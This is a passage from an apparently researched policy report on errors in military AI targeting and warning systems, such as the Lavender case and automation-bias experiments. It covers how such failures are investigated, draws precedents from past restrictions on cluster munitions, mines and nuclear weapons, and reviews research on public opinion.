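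In other cases the dispute is about an error rate that commanders allegedly knew and accepted. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham investigated Lavender, an Israeli system, for +972 Magazine and Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers said that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90 per cent of them correct. According to the officers, the army then approved wide use of the list. They described checks of around 20 seconds per name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

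The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Its statement gave no error rate, so the 10 per cent figure rests on unnamed officers and a sample that nobody outside the military has seen.

If their account is right, more testing would have changed little. A sample of 300 names with 30 errors puts the true error rate between about 7 and 14 per cent, or roughly 2,600 to 5,200 people on a list of 37,000. Even the lower figure is far above what most people would accept for a list of people to kill. The failure would lie in the rule used to approve the list, and the remedy would be a stricter limit on errors or a proper check of each name.

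The 10 per cent figure may also be too low, because it depends on who counted as a militant. One of Abraham's sources said the training data treated some civil defence workers as Hamas operatives. A reviewer using the same loose definition would mark such people as correctly identified. An investigator would need the definition and the checked sample as well as the percentage.

### Experiments on automation bias

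When researchers know the right answer, experiments can measure how often people catch a machine's mistakes. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some students had an automated aid that was usually reliable but failed to flag certain events. They responded correctly to 59 per cent of those events, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid.

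*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports a much larger test, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an adversary. Some then received advice from a human analyst and others from an AI system, and they could change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew the most. Task difficulty, people's self-confidence and whether the adviser was described as highly competent also made a difference.

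This suggests that a short introductory course on AI could make operators more trusting without making them better judges. But the study compared people who already had different levels of knowledge, so something else may explain the difference. The participants were also members of the public answering a survey, with no lives at stake.

For *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues showed participants pictures of civilian victims of drone strikes to make the stakes feel higher. They then asked them to identify enemies and allies in a simulated drone mission, and a robot agreed or disagreed with each choice. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision 58 per cent of the time in one experiment and 67 per cent in the other. The robot's advice was random, so following it made them less accurate.

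*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023), unlike some other studies, found no sign that people favour machines: its Dutch participants did not follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert. But a person can defer too much to both. An armed force has to measure, with its own crews and software, how many wrong recommendations its operators reject at the pace of a real operation.

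### Whether a human in the loop makes machine errors harmless

The argument for human approval is that a person will stop a software error before it does damage. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 support this argument, but the officers involved had separate sensor data and the authority to disbelieve the computer.

Without those conditions, approval achieves much less. In the Lavender case as the officers described it, a check that only confirmed the target was a man would catch 1 error in 20 if 95 per cent of the people wrongly marked were men. The error rate would fall from 10 per cent to about 9.5 per cent. Checking 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At an hour each, 100 analysts would need 37 ten-hour days. That is a lot of work, but an army could do it, so the short checks would have been at least partly a choice.

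People can also make errors. The Vincennes crew misread correct data, and in Minab, if CNN's sources are right, commanders overrode correct warnings. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often come from "false assumptions that go unchallenged" and that AI could speed up this kind of error. Lewis worries less about who decides than about whether anyone checks the result afterwards.

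The claim therefore holds only to the extent that the operator has independent information, enough time and real freedom to refuse. Officials who rely on human approval as a safeguard should slip known errors into exercises, then count how many errors operators stop and how many correct recommendations they reject.

### Whether blaming the operator shields the machine

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for operators who absorb the blame for a system they barely control, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. An inquiry that ends at "human error" gives nobody a reason to change the software, and it benefits both the suppliers and the officials who bought the system.

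The older cases only partly support this. The British board found that the Patriot crew had followed their rules, and the Defense Science Board blamed identification, communications and automation. Fogarty gave more weight to the role of the Vincennes crew but still asked for better displays. In both cases investigators had recordings or technical data and kept investigating after they found that someone had made a mistake.

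Blaming the machine can also shield people from blame. If the public had accepted that AI chose the school in Minab, attention would have moved away from whoever ignored the warnings and whoever let the database go out of date. Semafor's sources blame people instead, and readers cannot tell what those sources stand to gain. Early explanations from unnamed officials deserve the same caution whether they blame the machine or people.

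A finding of operator error should come with a substitution test. If most trained crews would have made the same mistake, the fault lies in the design, the pace or the training, even if a particular person pressed the button. It also helps to separate finding the cause from punishment. Amann and Dannenbaum (2026), in *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, ask whether the strike broke the laws of war. Officials can require fresh imagery without waiting for the answer.

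### The logs and access an investigator needs

None of these tests is possible without records from before, during and after the event:

- the sensor data and database entries as they stood at the time, with the date when someone last checked each one;
- the exact software version, its settings and cut-offs, and any instructions given to a language model;
- every output, including confidence scores, warnings and the options that the software ranked lower;
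- what each screen showed, what the operator opened, and how long they spent before approving;
- voice recordings, messages and orders, with all clocks set to the same time;
- the rules then in force, who had changed them, and what training the crew had received;
- images and reports from after the strike, including those that contradict the first account.

The investigator also needs the same records for uses in which nothing went wrong. If an operator approved a mistaken strike in ten seconds but approved every correct one just as quickly, the speed does little to explain why that strike went wrong. It does show how brief the checks usually are, and that may justify a restriction on every unit that works at the same pace.

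Investigators need access to the software and witnesses as much as they need the logs. Engineers must be able to rerun a sealed copy of the software, with the supplier's help but without the supplier controlling the result. They can't do this if the supplier has updated the model and kept no copy of the old version. Witnesses need the same protection that military safety investigators can already promise. The investigator should come from outside the command that carried out the strike, and that command should not be able to withhold the report. At Minab the investigating officer reportedly came from outside the command, but CENTCOM still kept the findings.

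For nuclear warning, the record has to be useful during the event as well as afterwards. Shanahan warns that leaders in a real crisis may have no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence they are given. Any disclosure of AI use should therefore arrive with the assessment and identify the sensor readings behind it.

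## Learning from earlier weapons restrictions

Even when investigators agree on what went wrong, a government has to decide how much to restrict. Earlier decisions offer some guidance, because governments have restricted unreliable or cruel weapons for more than a century. They acted on very different evidence, including duds that clearance teams dug out of fields, two plane crashes and a warning from engineers, and in one case they acted without any malfunction.

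### Failure rates measured in the field

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in the air and scatters small bombs, called bomblets, over a wide area. Some bomblets fail to explode, and these duds can kill people years later. Israel Military Industries designed the M85 bomblet to leave fewer duds. Each one has a fuze that should fire on impact and a self-destruct mechanism that should fire if the fuze doesn't. By 2007 many governments regarded the M85 as the most reliable bomblet available, and some said it failed less than 1 per cent of the time.

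In *M85*, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) compared that claim with what remained in southern Lebanon after Israel used the bomblet there in 2006. Of the six sites they studied in detail, three gave enough data for a firm dud rate. The table lists their results alongside earlier figures. The last column assumes the usual load of 49 bomblets per shell.

| Source of the figure | Dud rate | Duds per shell |
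|---|---|---|
| British commanders' assumption in Iraq, 2003 | 0.74% | 0.4 |
| Norwegian tests in 2006, average | 1.11% | 0.5 |
| Same tests, strongest firing charge | 1.47% | 0.7 |
| A bomb-disposal expert's recollection of Iraq | 4–8% | 2–4 |
| Three sites in Lebanon | 9.6–12.2% | 5–6 |

The sample was not random. Clearance teams had reported these sites because they contained duds, so places where every M85 exploded would be missing. This bias is unlikely to explain the result, because if the true rate were 1 per cent, only about 1 shell in 7,500 would leave five or more duds. King and colleagues also left out shells that had failed to open properly, which excluded 43 duds at one site. The true rate across Lebanon may have been below 10 per cent, since another clearance group estimated 1.5 to 3 per cent at a site it had only partly searched. But a rate of 1 per cent is hard to believe.

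The tests were misleading partly because the testers fired onto hard ground, which helps the impact fuze to work. The self-destruct mechanism was also of limited help, because it works only after an M85 bomblet has armed itself by spinning. If the bomblet is damaged as it leaves the shell, it may never arm, and then neither the impact fuze nor the self-destruct mechanism works. In the Norwegian tests, removing the self-destruct mechanism would have raised the dud rate only from 1.11 to 1.38 per cent.

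The low official dud rate may itself have caused harm. Human Rights Watch thought the promise of reliability had "lulled" British forces into taking less care. Britain fired 102,802 M85 submunitions in Iraq. At the official rate of 0.74 per cent, they would have left about 760 duds, but the expert's recollection implies between 4,000 and 8,000.

### How the M85 findings shaped a treaty

In February 2007, 46 governments agreed in Oslo to ban cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians", but they did not agree on which ones those were. France, Switzerland, the Netherlands and Britain argued that accurate and reliable types should stay legal, and some states wanted to exempt any bomblet with a self-destruct mechanism or a failure rate below 1 per cent.

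Colin King and colleagues presented their findings to delegates in Vienna that December. Borrie (2008) writes in *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won* that the presentation "made a strong impression". At the final talks in Dublin, the diplomat in charge of defining cluster munitions often asked King to assess proposed exemptions. Campaigners also put the burden of proof on governments that wanted to keep their weapons. Human Rights Watch (2025) recalls challenging them to "demonstrate conclusively" that any particular type was accurate and reliable enough.

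The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which 107 governments adopted in May 2008, sets no permitted failure rate. It exempts a weapon only if it has fewer than ten submunitions, each of which weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and has both electronic self-destruction and electronic self-deactivation. The M85 does not qualify for this exemption. An inspector can check most of these features by looking at the weapon, whereas King and colleagues had argued that nobody could reliably check compliance with a failure rate.

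Besides the dud rates, Borrie credits survivors who attended the talks, well-organised campaigners, and a letter from retired British generals calling on Britain to give up its stocks. The M85 study mattered most because it undermined the main argument for an exemption.

A low failure rate can also produce many failures when a weapon is used in large numbers. Clearance officials estimated that Israel had fired about four million bomblets of all types into Lebanon. Even a 1 per cent failure rate would have left 40,000 duds. Targeting software with a low error rate can likewise produce many errors if it lets a force strike more often.

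The ban has held fairly well among the states that joined. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026) counts 112 parties and no confirmed use by any of them, although nobody has established who used cluster munitions in Mali, a party, in May 2026. Mines Action Canada (2026) reports that 42 parties have destroyed stockpiles containing 179 million submunitions. The ban has held partly because states that expected to need the weapons tended to stay out. But Britain agreed to the ban only five years after using M85s on a large scale.

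The treaty has had much less effect on other states. Russia, Ukraine, Iran, Myanmar and Thailand all used cluster munitions between mid-2025 and mid-2026, and the weapons killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first state to leave the treaty, and pointed to improved safety mechanisms. Norwegian People's Aid, which helped produce the M85 study, re-released it that September and replied that no new design changed the study's main conclusions.

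### The American 1 per cent standard

The United States stayed out of the treaty and set its own limit. In June 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered that cluster munitions used after 2018 must leave less than 1 per cent of their submunitions unexploded. Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2019) calls this requirement "unwaiverable". Before the deadline, senior regional commanders had to approve any use of less reliable types. Most of the stockpile was far above the limit. Military Times' *US Army wants to manufacture 30000 155mm cluster shells per year* (2025) puts the dud rate of the older American bomblets at 2 to 14 per cent.

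The rule never took full effect. On 30 November 2017, thirteen months before the deadline, Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan replaced it with a policy that let commanders use the old stocks in extreme situations and keep them, with no deadline, until enough replacements arrived. New purchases still had to meet the 1 per cent limit or have advanced safety features. According to The War Zone's *Here's What You Need to Know About the US Military's New Cluster Munition Policy*, a weapon above the limit could qualify if it disarmed or destroyed itself within 15 minutes. This brought back the kind of exemption that the treaty's negotiators had rejected.

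The Pentagon defended keeping the old bomblets by saying that years of tight budgets had held back replacements while rivals improved their forces, not by arguing that the bomblets had become more reliable. Shanahan also cited a possible war with North Korea. A spokesman quoted in Inside Defense's *DOD to retain stockpiles of 'relatively safe' cluster munitions* warned of a "critical capability gap" that could lead to more military and civilian deaths. Human Rights Watch's *US Embraces Cluster Munitions* (2017) objected that the delay was indefinite.

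The evidence of failure was as strong as ever, but the cost of restriction, C_r, was higher than officials had expected in 2008, when they assumed that better weapons would reduce it within ten years. The armed forces had little reason to hurry, because slow progress on replacements strengthened the case for dropping the deadline. A similar deadline for AI would need funding for the alternative from the start and someone outside the programme to report on progress.

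### Numerical limits in a treaty

Treaty rules on weapons that fail to switch themselves off go back to the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. Both sides laid sea mines, many of which drifted into shipping lanes. China, which was neutral, told the 1907 peace conference at The Hague that the mines had killed 500 to 600 of its citizens. The conference responded with a convention on mines that explode on contact with a ship.

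Landmines raised a similar problem later in the century, when aircraft and artillery began scattering them over areas that nobody could mark or map accurately. In 1996 governments set limits on how often these remotely delivered mines could fail, in Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a framework treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm.

| Weapon | Requirement |
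|---|---|
| Drifting sea mine (1907) | Harmless within one hour after the person who laid it loses control of it |
| Moored sea mine (1907) | Harmless as soon as it breaks loose |
| Torpedo (1907) | Harmless if it misses |
| Scattered anti-personnel mine (1996) | No more than 10% of activated mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days |
| Same mine, with a back-up that deactivates it (1996) | No more than 1 in 1,000 activated mines still work after 120 days |

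If an army scattered 10,000 such mines and all of them activated, up to 1,000 could remain after a month, and up to ten could still work after four months. If self-destruction fails 10 per cent of the time, the back-up, usually a battery that runs down, may fail in no more than 1 per cent of those cases. By the rule of three, if an army tested about 3,000 mines and none still worked after 120 days, it could be 95 per cent confident that the mines met the limit of one in 1,000. It could test them all at the same time.

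The limits cover only activated mines, so a mine that never arms does not count as a failure, although it remains on the ground. King and colleagues criticised the same distinction for bomblets. If 5,000 bomblets leave 350 duds and only 35 are armed, the failure rate is 7 per cent, but the "hazardous dud rate" is 0.7 per cent. Norwegian researchers put 133 supposedly harmless unarmed duds in a cement mixer to imitate rough handling, and 32 exploded. A supplier of targeting software could similarly lower its reported error rate by excluding any error that an operator was meant to catch.

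Field results also raised doubts about the reliability of scattered mines. American forces used about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War, and test results implied that about a dozen would fail. In 2002 the US General Accounting Office reported that contractors had found well over a thousand failed mines in one sector of Kuwait.

Neither set of rules worked very well. The 1907 convention applied only if every state in a war had joined it, and drifting mines remained a danger in both world wars. In 2022 they appeared in the Black Sea, and Russia and Ukraine blamed each other. Amended Protocol II let states delay its technical requirements for up to nine years, as China and Pakistan did, and it gave nobody the power to inspect mines. Many other governments thought it too weak and banned anti-personnel mines altogether in 1997. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have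 since left that ban, so the protocol's 1996 limits matter more for them again.

### Accidents: Palomares and Thule

From the late 1950s, the US Strategic Air Command kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. The National Security Archive describes an early trial in 1958, in which B-52s flew continuously from Maine over Canada and Greenland, refuelling on the way. Larger operations ran from 1960 to 1968.

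On 17 January 1966, a B-52 collided with its refuelling aircraft over the Spanish village of Palomares, and seven airmen died. Three of the B-52's four hydrogen bombs fell on land. The conventional explosives in two of them detonated and scattered plutonium, and the navy took almost three months to recover the fourth bomb from the sea. On 21 January 1968, another B-52 caught fire near Thule Air Base in Greenland and crashed onto sea ice. One of the crew died, and the conventional explosives in all four bombs detonated. Neither accident caused a nuclear explosion.

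After Palomares, the United States promised to stop flying nuclear weapons over Spain, which moved the risk elsewhere. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara wanted to end the flights altogether because long-range missiles and better warning radars had made them less necessary. The military chiefs objected, and the two sides settled on a smaller programme. Within days of the Thule crash, McNamara ordered nuclear weapons off the airborne bombers. The Walske criteria followed less than two months later.

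The accidents therefore settled an existing argument over whether to stop the flights. They showed that crashes with nuclear weapons on board would keep happening, at a time when missiles had made the flights less necessary. They did not establish how likely a nuclear explosion was. Scott Sagan later pointed out the further danger that a crash into the warning radar at Thule could have looked like the start of a Soviet attack.

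This restriction remained in force. *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), an expert panel's report to the House Armed Services Committee, found that no American nuclear weapon had scattered plutonium in an accident since the flights ended. If accidents like Palomares and Thule had continued at a rate of two every eight years, the chance of 22 years without one would have been about 0.4 per cent. Other safety improvements may explain part of this record, but keeping the bombers on the ground removed the risk of their crashing in another country.

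### Analysis before an accident: the SRAM-A

Bombers on the ground could still catch fire. From 1972, many of those on alert carried the SRAM-A, a short-range nuclear missile for destroying air defences on the way to a target. In September 1980, an engine fire burned for about three hours on a B-52 loaded with these missiles in North Dakota, but the wind kept the flames away from the weapons. The War Zone's *The Time When A Burning B-52 Nearly Caused A Nuclear Catastrophe* quotes a description of what might have happened as "worse than Chernobyl".

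Engineers already knew about the weakness. In 1974 Sandia, which designs the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, wrote to the government that seven types of air-delivered weapon needed to be retired or modified. The response was "mostly delaying actions", according to a history by William Stevens, a former Sandia safety official, published by the National Security Archive. The expert panel likewise found in 1990 that serious problems had gone unattended for at least a decade.

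Public testimony finally led to a restriction. On 23 May 1990 the directors of the three nuclear weapons laboratories unanimously told a Senate subcommittee that SRAM-A missiles should come off alert aircraft, because a fire could make them explode and spread radioactive material. The recommendation seemed to surprise the Pentagon, according to a Washington Post account reprinted in the Roanoke Times (1990). The Air Force replied that the SRAM-A was "a safe weapon system" and that new handling procedures had dealt with the problem. An Energy Department official wanted to wait for a safety study.

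On 8 June, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered the missiles off the bombers until the study was complete, as Stars and Stripes reported in *Bombers' missiles ordered removed* (1990). By the end of the year he had permanently banned loading them on alert B-52s in peacetime. The ban soon mattered less, because President George H. W. Bush took every American bomber off alert in September 1991. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2012) describes this as the first time in more than 30 years that none was on alert.

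The directors thought an accident was unlikely, but even a low probability justified the restriction because it had so few drawbacks. The bombers could still carry other nuclear weapons, the missiles could be reloaded in a crisis, and the Cold War was ending.

Restricting the W88, the Trident submarine warhead, would have cost more, because redesigning a new missile was far more expensive than unloading an old one. The laboratory directors had concerns about the W88 too, and the expert panel pointed out that it used ordinary high explosive and sat close to a rocket motor whose fuel could detonate. The panel called for an urgent review of whether to redesign it. But Cheney insisted that the W88 was safe "when properly and safely deployed", the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported, and the warhead is still in service.

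### No failure evidence: blinding lasers

In October 1995 governments banned blinding laser weapons, even though the weapons worked as their designers intended. By then several armies had developed lasers that could damage eyes or optical equipment at long range, and a Chinese company was advertising a portable one. With no record of malfunction in battle to examine, the International Committee of the Red Cross brought together eye doctors, soldiers and lawyers, who concluded that such weapons could blind many people permanently and that medicine could do little for the victims.

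The United States at first opposed a ban on blinding lasers. Some officials argued that it was better to blind a soldier than to kill one, and others worried about losing lasers that measure distance or guide bombs. The Pentagon changed its policy in September 1995 and cancelled a portable laser that the Army was about to buy. The resulting treaty, Protocol IV to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, prohibits lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye. It does not cover lasers that temporarily dazzle people, or incidental blindness from other military uses of lasers.

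More than 100 states have joined the ban on blinding laser weapons, and there is no confirmed case of an army using a banned laser in combat. That is a good record, but armies gave up little. They had not come to depend on these weapons, and they kept the lasers they valued most.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The M85 bomblets in Lebanon dated from 1990, so a dud rate measured in 2006 was useful evidence about old M85 stocks. But evidence about an AI system can become outdated with its next update. This may happen more often under the Pentagon's new procedures for "Accelerated Mission Software", which came into force in September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*).

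Updates do not always make old evidence irrelevant, however. Switzerland claimed that changes to its version of the M85 bomblet set it apart from the Israeli one. King and colleagues answered that most of the causes of failure would remain. Officials can likewise ask which causes of failure remain after an AI model is updated. If a supplier fixes a flaw that made a model mistake lorries for launchers in snow, the model should have to repeat the snow trials, but its errors in smoke should still count against it. Unlike with bomblets, a supplier can correct every copy of a piece of software at once. This favours a temporary halt over a permanent ban when engineers can fix the flaw.

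Limits on AI would also be hard to verify from abroad. Fujimoto and Benz contrast this with a 1987 treaty that banned one Soviet missile but allowed another that looked the same from the outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. There is no equivalent measurement for AI, and a drone that needs an operator's approval may look identical to one that does not.

AI may also be worth more to armed forces than any of these weapons. The Pentagon abandoned its 1 per cent rule to keep a type of shell, so a limit on software that speeds up planning across an army would face stronger resistance. But AI's value varies by use. A drone that loses its radio link may be useless without autonomy, whereas a warning centre that still practises its older procedures can manage without AI.

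A bomblet has one purpose, while a single AI model may translate documents, schedule repairs and rank targets. Banning the model would also stop its harmless work, and banning only one product would let another do the dangerous work. The protocol on blinding laser weapons is a better precedent because it prohibits lasers for only one purpose. But it applies to weapons "specifically designed" for that purpose, a test that fits AI badly because developers rarely design a general-purpose model for any single military task. A rule for AI would have to specify the prohibited use, such as selecting people to attack without an operator's approval.

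### Which precedents are still useful

The decisions on airborne alert and the SRAM-A are the best guides for a government restricting its own forces. McNamara and Cheney changed how the military deployed a weapon, so they needed neither a precise failure rate nor a way to inspect foreign arsenals. Such a restriction can also remain in force when software is updated, as an order that no bomber may start its engines on an AI warning alone would apply to every version of the model. Both decisions depended on having a good alternative, so they support quick action only where people or older systems can take over.

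The M85 case supports giving field records more weight than a supplier's tests, and it is another example of safeguards that fail together. It is less useful for drafting a treaty, because the cluster munitions convention could list a weapon's physical features, and AI has few that matter.

Numerical limits would be weakest in a treaty on AI, because other states could not repeat the tests on each new version. Such limits could still work inside one armed force, where testers have access to the software and can halt an update that fails. The laser protocol is the closest precedent for banning uses that people would reject however well the AI performed, such as leaving a nuclear launch decision to software. It is also part of the framework treaty under which governments have discussed autonomous weapons. However, its success is weak evidence that states would give up something they consider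 essential.

Governments eventually acted in all of these examples, which makes restriction look easier than it usually is. Sandia's 1974 letter helps correct that impression. If the laboratory directors had not spoken publicly in 1990, the SRAM-A might have stayed on alert bombers until they stood down in 1991, and its record would have looked like proof that it was safe.

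## How public and expert reactions to failures shape policy

In June 1990, Defense Secretary Cheney ordered the SRAM-A missile off alert bombers, just after the laboratory directors had spoken publicly about its danger. The missile was no more dangerous than it had been a month earlier, but more people knew about the danger and some of them were asking for a specific remedy.

### From a failure to a rule

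Five things usually have to happen before a failure leads to a restriction. First, someone outside the programme learns of it. Second, investigators or the press connect it to a cause that a rule could address. Third, it gets enough attention to compete with other problems. Fourth, some group demands a particular change. Fifth, there is a chance to enact that change, such as a yearly defence bill, a treaty conference or a minister willing to sign an order.

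Most failures do not clear all five of these hurdles. If failures had an even chance of clearing each one, only 1 in 32 would lead to a rule. The absence of a restriction after a failure is therefore poor evidence that the failure was harmless.

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, harmful event that draws attention to a problem. Birkland, in *After Disaster*, compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Birkland (1998) writes in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* that most focusing events change which issues dominate debate in their field. They can also mobilise interest groups, which then try to widen the issue or contain it. After a drone strikes the wrong lorry, for example, campaigners may blame autonomous weapons in general, while the supplier blames one camera.

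The amount of damage alone does not determine whether a disaster changes policy. Lecture slides on Birkland's work from MIT OpenCourseWare list media coverage, deaths and damage, the area affected, the number of people speaking up and the tone of the debate as influences on attention. Several earthquakes led to policy change, but the slides name only one hurricane, Andrew in 1992, that influenced state policy as much. One likely reason is that earthquakes have an established community of engineers and seismologists who can give legislators a draft building code while the disaster is still in the news.

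Attention to a failure tends to fade without policy change when nobody has a proposal ready. It can also fade while the cause is secret or disputed, or when officials announce a fix that sounds complete, as Defense Secretary Brown did after the false alarm of November 1979. Victims abroad are at a further disadvantage because they cannot vote for the legislators who would write the rule.

A false alarm in a warning centre has almost none of the features that draw public attention to a failure. It leaves no damage or pictures, and its few witnesses have security clearances. The NORAD false alarms led to a Senate investigation only after several had occurred in less than a year.

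### How evidence of error changes public support

Public opinion has a direct role in the legal argument over autonomous weapons. The Martens Clause, a provision in the law of war, appeals to the "dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers a weapon. Campaigners cite polls as evidence of what the public finds unacceptable.

*How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter 2013) reports that about 55 per cent of Americans opposed these weapons when asked without arguments for either side. *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Horowitz 2016) describes an experiment on how firm such opposition is. In a convenience sample of Americans, 48 per cent of those who got a neutral question were opposed, 38 per cent were in favour and 15 per cent were unsure. Other participants read that the weapons would protect American troops, or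 that they were or were not more effective than the alternatives. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary.

Carpenter objected in Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016) that half the participants in Horowitz's experiment still opposed the weapons after reading the most favourable description, and that no version mentioned civilian deaths or robots going haywire. Horowitz replied that baseline opposition was already known, so the useful test was whether favourable information could weaken it. He suspected that unfavourable information would strengthen it, but did not test this.

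A later experiment varied the risk of error directly. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2024) asked 999 Americans in June 2022 to imagine a strike on a suspected insurgent camp in a Nigerian village. Participants chose between a drone with a human pilot and one that picked its own target. Some also read data from past operations on how often each type had mistaken civilians for insurgents.

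| What participants read about the risk to civilians | Share choosing the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| Both drones carry the same risk | about 13% |
| The piloted drone is somewhat riskier | about 61% |
| The piloted drone is much riskier | about 66% |

The last three figures are approximations based on the study's odds ratios. The odds of participants choosing the autonomous drone were about ten times as high when it had a modest safety advantage as when the risks were equal. A larger advantage made no statistically significant further difference, and about a third of participants still wanted a human pilot.

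Part of the initial aversion arose because people guessed that the autonomous drone was less reliable. In a separate sample, 300 people who read nothing about risk estimated the chance of misidentification at about 55 per cent on average for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the piloted one. But people who thought the risks were equal still tended to prefer the piloted one. Telling participants that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths made no significant difference.

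The experiment suggests that credible error rates can change many people's minds. It is a weaker guide to what happens after a real failure, because participants read a statistic and did not see anyone die. Support also had little room to fall below 7 per cent, so the design was much better at detecting increases in support than decreases.

The sensitivity to risk does not seem to be limited to Americans. Rosendorf and colleagues have since run a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that information about targeting risks had similar effects in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

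Some people would oppose autonomous weapons whatever the test results. In a 2020 Ipsos survey cited by Rosendorf and colleagues, 66 per cent of opponents said that letting machines decide to kill would cross a moral line, while 42 per cent worried about technical failures. Horowitz and Maxey (2026) argue in *Morally opposed?* that the stability of people's attitudes depends on moral conviction and on whether they are concerned with the weapon's inherent nature or its results. A lower failure rate should persuade someone who worries about results, but not someone who thinks a machine should never decide to kill.

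Opposition is also narrower than the phrase "killer robots" suggests. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI, including analysing satellite images, identifying targets for future air strikes, and a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defence system was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating fell below the middle of the seven-point scale only in Britain, at 3.89.

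In a survey Ipsos conducted in January 2026, the best predictor of support for military AI was whether people thought AI benefited society in general. People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, perhaps because they feared that rivals would have it too. If so, news of a dangerous failure might lead some people to demand more military AI. The survey took place before the war with Iran, so it does not measure reactions to the school strike in Minab.

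### Whether people punish machine errors more

People can react to a machine's error by refusing to use it again, by distrusting other machines, or by blaming it. Experimental results differ across these three reactions.

Of the ways people react to an algorithm's errors, refusing to use it has the strongest evidence. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported five experiments in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). Participants saw forecasts made by a statistical model, a person, both or neither, then chose whether the model's or the person's future forecasts would determine their bonus. Those who had seen the model forecast, and make errors, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person.

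People also generalize more readily from an algorithm's failure than from a person's. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, ran 13 studies with 3,724 participants, mostly about government services such as disability benefits. Participants who learned that one algorithm had failed expected a different algorithm to fail too, but they were less ready to expect this of a second official when the first had made the mistake. Longoni and colleagues attribute the effect to a belief that algorithms are all much alike, whereas people differ.

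Studies differ on whether people blame machines more or less than humans. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) contrasts two studies of shared or automated driving. Awad and colleagues found that when a human and an automated driver both made errors, people blamed the automated driver less. Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more across the situations they tested. In another experiment, participants assigned fairly similar blame to a human, a group and an AI-driven robot.

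In the first experiment of the 2026 study *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, 50 participants rated an AI system's blame for a harmful outcome at 78 out of 100 on average, and its user's at 45. The system and the user had done different things, so the result does not show that people judge the same error more harshly when a machine makes it.

Whether the harsher reaction is a bias depends on what the error implies about future errors. Suppose a force has 200 drones, each drone assesses 50 vehicles a month, and 1 vehicle in 100 is a lorry under a tarpaulin. If one operator always mistakes such lorries for missile launchers, that operator will make the mistake about once every two months. If the model used by all the drones always makes the same mistake, the fleet will make it about 100 times a month. It is reasonable to react much more strongly to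 the model's error, at least until engineers have fixed it.

This reasoning does not justify abandoning a model, as Dietvorst's participants did, when it has already shown a lower error rate than its human rival. The forecasts were frequent and the errors ordinary, so the model's record was better evidence than any single mistake. The reasoning also does not justify distrusting every other algorithm after one fails. Longoni and colleagues note that government agencies buy from various suppliers or build their own systems, so one agency's failure may be weak evidence about another's software.

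Military AI products with different names may run on the same underlying model or use the same target database. When one fails, officials can ask which other systems share the faulty part instead of adopting the public's general suspicion. People can also make the same error if they all learned the same bad procedure. A mistake that most of a force's crews would have made should count heavily against the whole force.

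### What officers and nuclear specialists think

In Carpenter's 2013 survey, members of the armed forces, veterans and their families were more opposed to autonomous weapons than the general public, and active-duty troops were the most opposed.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) tested behaviour as well as opinion. They gave 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point the aircraft-identification task that Horowitz and Kahn had used in nine countries. The cadets' trust in an algorithm's advice was better calibrated than that of 702 members of the public of similar age and education.

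That is mildly encouraging for human review, but the cadets had never made such a decision in combat. Fewer than half of those invited took part, for a small amount of course credit, and volunteers may have been unusually interested in AI. Kahn and colleagues also cannot separate the effect of military training from other differences between the groups. In earlier surveys they cite, some military respondents trusted AI in principle but were cautious about its proper use and oversight.

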